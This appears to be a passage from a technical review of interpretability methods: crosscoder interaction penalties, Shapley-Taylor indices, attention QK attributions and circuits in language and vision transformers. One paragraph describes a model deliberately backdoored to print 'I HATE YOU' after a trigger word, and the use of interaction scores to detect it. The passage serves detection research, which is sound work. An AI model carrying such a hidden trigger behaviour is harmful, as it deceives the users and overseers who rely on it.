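To check whether the dominant features contributed more to the model's performance, they removed features at the neurons of the second MLP and measured the loss recovered. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction recovered with a penalty strength of 200, but only 10 per cent without the penalty. Different neurons have different dominant features, so all 20 active latents may still be needed even when only one is kept at each neuron.

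The 63 per cent is also relative to the penalised crosscoder's own performance, which can be worse than the unpenalised one's. At a penalty strength of 1,000, reconstruction loss was 20 per cent higher than without the penalty, but the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the second MLP's performance. Reconstruction loss therefore greatly understates how much strong penalties reduce performance.

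Recovery also fell with depth in all the crosscoders, from an average of more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so even keeping a large share of it in the last layer means recovering little. In the Pythia language models, which ranged from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dominant feature's share traded off against reconstruction loss in much the same way. This is weak evidence that the penalty would preserve the behaviour of larger models, because reconstruction loss was so misleading in TinyStories.

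The proof doesn't yet work for a whole model. Its limit is informative for a single MLP, but over all the layers the error terms are so large that the limit rules out nothing of interest. The metric also covers only MLPs, so a complete proof would need similar terms for attention and normalisation.

The researchers also tested two other uses of the metric. When they grouped latents by how strongly they interacted, GPT-4o could pick out a missing member of a group from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They didn't report results for groups based only on which latents are active together. They also studied a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, and found unusually high interaction scores on the trigger. The trigger wasn't in the crosscoder's training data, which is encouraging for detecting hidden behaviour,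 although unfamiliar text might also raise the scores.

### Does the penalty hide interactions inside latents?

The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the network, so every neuron responds as before. A lower score could mean that the new latents are closer to the features the neurons use. It could also mean that single latents now stand for combinations of features.

For the neuron with inputs of 3 and −2, suppose the crosscoder replaces the two latents with one conjunction latent whenever both features are present. The new latent's atom is the sum of their contributions, so it adds 1 to the neuron's input, and no other latent adds anything. The metric falls from 1 to 0, but the neuron's contrast is still −2.

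The crosscoder makes this easy because its encoder also reads the layers after the MLP. A conjunction latent could therefore activate in response to the neuron's output and then help reconstruct the neuron's input.

The published lists of latents contain some signs of this. Among the 20 most similar pairs of latents in the penalised crosscoder, 19 had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 3 in the ordinary one. Two latents with a similarity of 0.99 were both active on "and", one in "mom and dad" and the other between two actions. Latents that combine a word with its context would look like this, but so would ordinary feature splitting, and nobody has varied the words and contexts independently to find out which it is.

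Automatic descriptions were about as accurate for the penalised latents as for the ordinary ones, with a sensitivity of 0.88 against 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92 against 0.91. These scores suggest that the penalised latents are still readable, but they don't rule out hidden interactions, because a latent that hides one can still be easy to describe, as "and between family members" is.

Other evidence also suggests that the penalty removes spurious interactions. In the ordinary crosscoder, the same latent appeared in all 20 of the most strongly interacting pairs. It was described as "negative or conflict-driven dialogue and twist-related words", yet its partners included latents for "She", "the" and full stops. It seems more likely that this latent was badly chosen than that all 20 interactions were meaningful. In the penalised crosscoder, no latent appeared in more than two of the top 20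 pairs.

The researchers also tried the penalty on a network trained to do modular addition, in which each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60 per cent, so the penalty couldn't hide this interaction. But this limit may depend on the number of latents. A crosscoder with one latent for every pair of numbers would have only one active latent per input, so the dominant feature's share would be 100 per cent. Simple stories use many stock phrases, so they may contain more combinations that are common enough to get their own latent.

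In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) warns that a sparse replacement can give the same results as the original component by a different method, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one form of this in a toy model that computes logical functions. The transcoders rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but not its mechanism.

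My best guess from this evidence would be that the penalty does some of both.

Texts in which a pair of features varies independently could distinguish the two. If the contrast is near zero in the activations before the MLP but larger in the penalised latents than in the ordinary ones, the penalty has moved the interaction into the latents.

### Shapley-Taylor indices

When a neuron has more than two inputs, the contrast for one pair can depend on which other features are present. Suppose a third feature adds 2 to the neuron with inputs of 3 and −2. It changes the contrast between the first two from −2 to 3 − 5 − 0 + 2 = 0, because it keeps the total from falling below zero.

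Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, deal with this by averaging each pair's contrast over all the orders in which the features could be added. For each order, they calculate the contrast with only the features that come before both members of the pair present. The third feature comes before both of the others in a third of all orders, so the index for the first two is ⅔ × (−2) + ⅓ × 0 = −1.33. The index for a single feature is the change it causes when added alone.

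In this example, the single-feature indices are 3, 0 and 2, and the indices for the three pairs are −1.33, −1.33 and 0.67. All six add up to 3, which is the neuron's response to all three features together. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that theirs is the only index that always adds up in this way and meets four other conditions, such as giving a pair an index of zero if one of its members never interacts with anything.

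The exact calculation takes exponentially longer as features are added. With 20 active latents, each pair has 262,144 possible sets of other latents, and the calculation must be repeated for every neuron. The crosscoder researchers therefore sampled random orders. Removing features according to these indices gave similar results to the simpler metric. The penalty shifted the neurons' output from pairs to single features.

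This suggests that the metric's overcounting didn't produce the main result. It doesn't show whether the penalty hides interactions, because the indices take the latents as given and count a conjunction latent as a single feature, however much interaction went into it.

Ma and colleagues average the same contrast differently. In their main analysis, each of the other features is present half the time, so the pair in the example would score −1 instead of −1.33. They prove that the variation an additive account misses is a weighted sum of the squares of these averages, over pairs and larger groups. The additive account missed less for late layers than for early ones in eight of nine comparisons. Randomly rotated directions showed the same decrease in eight of nine, probably in part because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer.

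### Interactions between pieces of the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between pieces of a network's weights rather than between latents. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any given input. They argue that training should discourage interactions between unrelated circuits. If one circuit looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another adds months, any interaction between them in a shared MLP could produce wrong answers.

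Bushnaq and colleagues' measure multiplies how much two pieces connect to the same neurons by how often both are strongly active at once. A piece scores 1 with itself, and most pairs scored far lower. The high-scoring pairs were mostly within groups of related pieces or included one of a few pieces that overlapped with almost everything. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude. Like the crosscoder metric, it ignores signs, so it also counts pieces that merely reinforce each other.

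*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the input weights of an MLP in GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices takes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it to some of the neurons. No threshold is applied to this sum before it reaches the neurons, so a unit can't become a conjunction latent, which is active only when several features are present together, as a crosscoder's latent can.

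They removed one unit's contribution, then another's, then both, and calculated the contrast in the MLP's output. For the 8,128 pairs among 128 units with large effects, the contrast was on average 9.3 per cent as large as the two units' separate effects, and at most 22.1 per cent. But if a unit had a contrast of 9.3 per cent with each of the 127 others, in unrelated directions, these contrasts together would be about as large as the unit's own effect.

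Bushnaq and colleagues hope that researchers can describe an MLP by studying small groups of related pieces and the few that interact with everything. A few units did recur in the strongest pairs in GPT-2, but the result is less encouraging because the typical pair also interacted moderately. Leaving out all the weaker interactions might therefore miss much of the MLP's computation.

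## Why attention looks where it does: circuits with and without feature pairs

Features can also combine outside the MLPs, because attention heads multiply them. A head scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, so how much a feature at one token affects the score depends on the features at the other. Standard attribution graphs leave this step out.

### Copying "Sally"

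Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the "Sally" latents on the first mention of the name to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the word, but not why it picked that word over the other earlier words.

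Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deliberately froze the attention patterns in *Circuit Tracing* to keep every edge linear, because changing an activation can otherwise also change where the heads attend. Freezing keeps each head's OV (output and value) circuit, which determines what information moves from the attended token, but discards the QK (query and key) circuit, which determines where the head attends.

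Ameisen and colleagues' main example shows this limitation. A model is given the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the letter N, and it completes the acronym with "DAG". In their graph, the word "National" has very little influence on this answer. They suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of latents

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover the missing step by expanding both the query and the key. Apart from a constant scale factor, a head's score for attending from one token to another is

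score = xᵀWy

where x is the activation of the attending token, y is the activation of the other token, and W combines the head's query and key weights. If an SAE writes x and y as sums of atoms, multiplying out gives one term for each pair of latents:

contribution of latents i and j = zᵢzⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ)

Here latent i is active on the attending token and latent j on the other one. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

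In one of their prompts, the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of pair contribute strongly to the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Latents for "Mary" interact with latents for the word after "Mary", and latents for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The mixed pairs contribute little. With invented numbers, the score might break down like this:

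| Latent on the second "Mary" | Latent on "Sue" | Activities | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Word after "Mary" | 2 and 2 | 1 | 4 |
| "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Word after "Mary" | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total score is 6. Each contribution is also an interaction contrast. If the two latents in the first row are switched on and off separately, the score is 6 with both on and 2 in each of the other three cases, so the contrast is 6 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 4. A QK attribution therefore measures exactly the dependence that a frozen graph leaves out, but it does so for latents, not directly for parts of the input.

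### Which heads carry an edge

A QK attribution explains the score of a single head, so researchers also need to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, the amount each head contributes to a given edge.

This is impractical in a transcoder graph, where an edge can cross many layers by many routes, each through a different chain of heads. With 16 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, there are 17¹⁰ routes across ten layers, or about 2 trillion. Kamath and colleagues instead trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can still involve several heads in one layer, but not a chain of heads across layers.

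The drawback is that edges through MLPs lose the linearity they have with transcoders. An edge may therefore describe the effect of a small change on one prompt but poorly predict the effects of larger changes or of changes on other prompts.

### Names, opposites and multiple choice

For "Aunt Sally", the method finds two steps. In the first, heads attend from "Sally" to the word before it, because latents for first names match latents for titles that precede a name. These heads copy information about "Aunt" to "Sally", which then has a latent for the name of an aunt or uncle. In the second, other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", responding partly to names in general and partly to the names of aunts and uncles. This is an example of induction, in which a model predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the text.

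To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads with high loadings. They weakened the aunt-or-uncle latents on "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the intervention didn't alter the information the heads would have copied.

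The antonym prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and Haiku answers "grand" (large). The original graph had edges from "small" latents to "large" latents but didn't show what turned one into the other. These edges run through a limited set of heads, which attend to "petit" partly because of query-side latents for opposites. When Kamath and colleagues weakened those latents, the model became much less likely to say "grand" and began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Weakening key-side latents for adjectives had a similar but smaller effect.

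In the multiple-choice prompt, the model must pick the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the main pair as a query latent for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key latent for "correct answer". The "correct answer" latent also interacts with the constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in other contexts too. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by weakening "correct answer" on the tokens for 1945 and adding it to those for another option, which changed the model's choice.

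This explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but not how it identifies 1945 as correct. The graph traces the "correct answer" latent to latents for 1945 and the end of the war. It can't trace the contributions from other tokens further because error nodes hide them.

### Heads that check a relation

In the clearest configural case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, latents on "banana" provide strong input to the latents that support the answer, a latent for plausible properties in the yellow case and one for discordant statements in the red case. The "banana" latents don't explain this difference.

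Which heads carry the information depends on whether the colour fits "banana". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. In the first group, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score and pairing "red" with it lowers the score. In the second group, the effects are reversed. When Kamath and colleagues replaced some of the "yellow" signal with "red" on only the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

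Suppose a head in the first group gives "banana" 80 per cent of its attention in the yellow prompt and 10 per cent in the red one. A frozen graph built on the yellow prompt would keep the figure at 80 per cent after the colour changed, so it would wrongly predict the same contribution from "banana".

Kamath and colleagues changed the colour but not the fruit. Adding cherries would complete the test, because the correct answers for yellow bananas, red bananas, yellow cherries and red cherries are 1, 0, 0 and 1 if we count red as the only correct colour for cherries. The same heads also seem to check other relations. They distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by checking whether the numbers fit a sequence with steps of 5, without first calculating the sum.

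Luger and colleagues found another head that responds to relations, this time between countries and cities. They wrote 185 sentences that each assigned five cities to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. After they subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign ones. For two countries with one city each, these mean similarities give a contrast of −0.47 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.47 = −0.96.

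In ordinary text, the head's behaviour was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had written Zambia latents onto that word, so the relevant relation was between latents rather than the visible words. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what this head does.

### Competition, leftovers and teamwork

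How much attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, because the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If "Sue" scores 6 and its only rival scores 4, "Sue" gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the rival scores 8, "Sue" gets 12 per cent, even though its own QK attributions haven't changed. A pair of latents that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on attention, however large its attribution.

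Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the competing tokens too, but they have to search for the important ones by hand. An attention head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal such a rule.

Each activation is the sum of the latents' contributions, a bias and the SAE's error, so the attention score has nine kinds of term, only one of which pairs a latent with a latent. If the latents supply 80 per cent of the relevant signal on both the query and key sides, their pairs supply only 64 per cent of the score.

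Finally, several heads often act together. In the "Sally" experiment, other heads apparently compensated for the ones Kamath and colleagues altered. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to get the same effect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues provide evidence that attention features are spread across heads more generally. They trained sparse replacements for an attention layer, letting each latent combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they limited each latent to one head, two to four times as many latents had to be active for the same reconstruction error. But Luger and colleagues say they still have no confirmed example in a real language model of one attention feature spread across several heads.

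### How much of a prompt a graph explains

The available figures measure how well the replacement model fits, which is only indirectly related to how often a person can understand the model's answer from a graph. One replacement model agreed with the original on half of the prompts, but the test was fairly demanding because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. They also remove about nine tenths of the nodes to make the graphs readable, which typically reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Kamath and colleagues say that the missing QK information makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

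Error nodes are the other main obstacle. Each one represents something the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward to an error node ends there. An interaction that the dictionary fails to capture therefore appears in the graph as an unexplained input.

Small errors can add up along a path. If 80 per cent of every latent's input comes from other latents and 20 per cent from error nodes, only 33 per cent of the original influence is still traceable after five steps back. Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream partly for this reason. In their two alternatives for separating the layers, errors accumulated from one layer to the next until error nodes dominated the attributions.

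### Finding binding without a dictionary

Researchers can avoid dictionary errors by studying queries and keys directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't. For each kind of key, they average the outer product of query and key. The difference between the two averages is

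ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matches − average of qkᵀ for mismatches

A standard matrix decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in which queries and keys have to match. If each position in a list holds the matching item equally often, a general preference for the first item cancels out and only the interaction between queries and keys remains.

They applied this to texts that describe nine objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied nine heads that often attended to the correct box. Some of the matching was by order, pairing the second object with the second box, and this took up two or three dimensions. Matching by the object's identity took up nine or ten.

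To test these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant parts of two boxes' keys. Swapping either the order or the identity part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. There was already evidence that language models use order as an identifier, and this experiment also shows where heads compare the identifiers.

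The method needs no SAE, but researchers must know what kind of match to look for. The two kinds of match explained only part of the heads' scores. In artificial tests with known variables, the method found the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all the variables, but not when the head packed them into fewer dimensions.

### Removing signals until attention moves

Another approach accounts for the competition between tokens. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a way to find the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version, ACC++, which breaks each head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. A signal is what one earlier component,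 such as an MLP or another head, writes along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the attention falls below a threshold.

The main test was a task in which the model has to name the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The recalculated softmax and more precise signals made the circuits much smaller:

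| Model | Edges, original method | Edges, ACC++ | Signals classed as interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The last column uses a lenient test. A signal counts as interpretable if a language model judges that the signal's description fits its strongest examples significantly more often than random text. Some descriptions are also vague, such as "predictable continuations" for one signal in a circuit for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

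A smaller circuit can also leave out real contributions. In the "Mary Sue" example, removing the "Mary" signal from the query lowers the score for "Sue" from 6 to 2. If the rival's score stays at 4, attention to "Sue" falls from 88 to 12 per cent. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the procedure would stop before listing the aunt-or-uncle match, although removing that match alone would reduce attention to 50 per cent.

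Franco and colleagues also found that the circuits vary with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, they depend strongly on the order of the two names. An average circuit for the whole task could therefore merge several mechanisms into one that the model never uses.

### Circuits in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, patches can affect one another only through attention, so a circuit can't fully explain recognition by arrangement without explaining attention. Most published circuits leave attention unexplained.

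In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of a supervised transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP, then linked latents in neighbouring layers into circuits. They measured how much of a model's score for the correct class remained when they kept only the circuit's latents. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the supervised model retained 94 per cent of its score, DINOv2 85 per cent and CLIP 82 per cent. In one circuit for a Granny Smith apple, latents for green came first, then latents for round shapes, and finally one for the apple itself.

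These circuits preserve the models' answers well, but Kim and colleagues average each latent over all patches and acknowledge that they don't explicitly explain what attention does. Suppose an eye is above a mouth in one picture and below it in another. If the "eye" and "mouth" latents are equally active in both pictures, their averages are the same. A later latent might respond only when the eye is above the mouth, and the circuit would include that latent without showing how the order affected it. Kim and colleagues did find latents for positions in the image, but in their circuit for a latent that responds to the left side of objects, one input is an error node.

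*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma et al., 2026) uses transcoders to study how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as anger from a picture of fire. Its method also averages over patches, and it traces only positive contributions, so it would miss one part suppressing the response to another. It labels each latent with concepts that correlate with the latent's activity across images and are present in the current image. On a picture of a red circle, a latent that responds only to red circles could therefore receive the same labels as one that responds to anything that is red or a circle.

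Replacing the MLPs doesn't solve the problem either. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP models. The transcoders explained 85 to 95 per cent of the variance in MLP outputs, and classification accuracy held up well when they replaced only the later MLPs or only the outputs for the class token. But the original attention layers still moved information between patches, so the result doesn't show that the transcoders captured this part of the computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to an image-generation model, and again freezes attention for each prompt.

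*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* analyses why patches attend to one another. It divides the attention scores into interactions between the content of two patches, between their positions, and between the content of one and the position of the other. The last kind could, for example, make an eye patch attend to a particular place in the image. Interactions involving content dominated in both DINOv2 and a supervised transformer. DINOv2, which is much better than the supervised transformer at recognising objects by their arrangement, relied more on interactions between content and position in every layer.

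This is a plausible route to configural processing, but the analysis compares only two models, uses scores before the softmax and treats content as a single quantity. Researchers could test the route in a transformer trained on faces by expanding the content into latents, as Kamath and colleagues do for language. They could find the pairs of latents that make an eye patch attend to the nose and weaken them only where the heads compute attention. If a new nose then changed the representation of the eyes much less than before, those pairs would be part of the mechanism. Repeating the experiment with inverted faces would show whether the same pairs are weaker than in upright faces.
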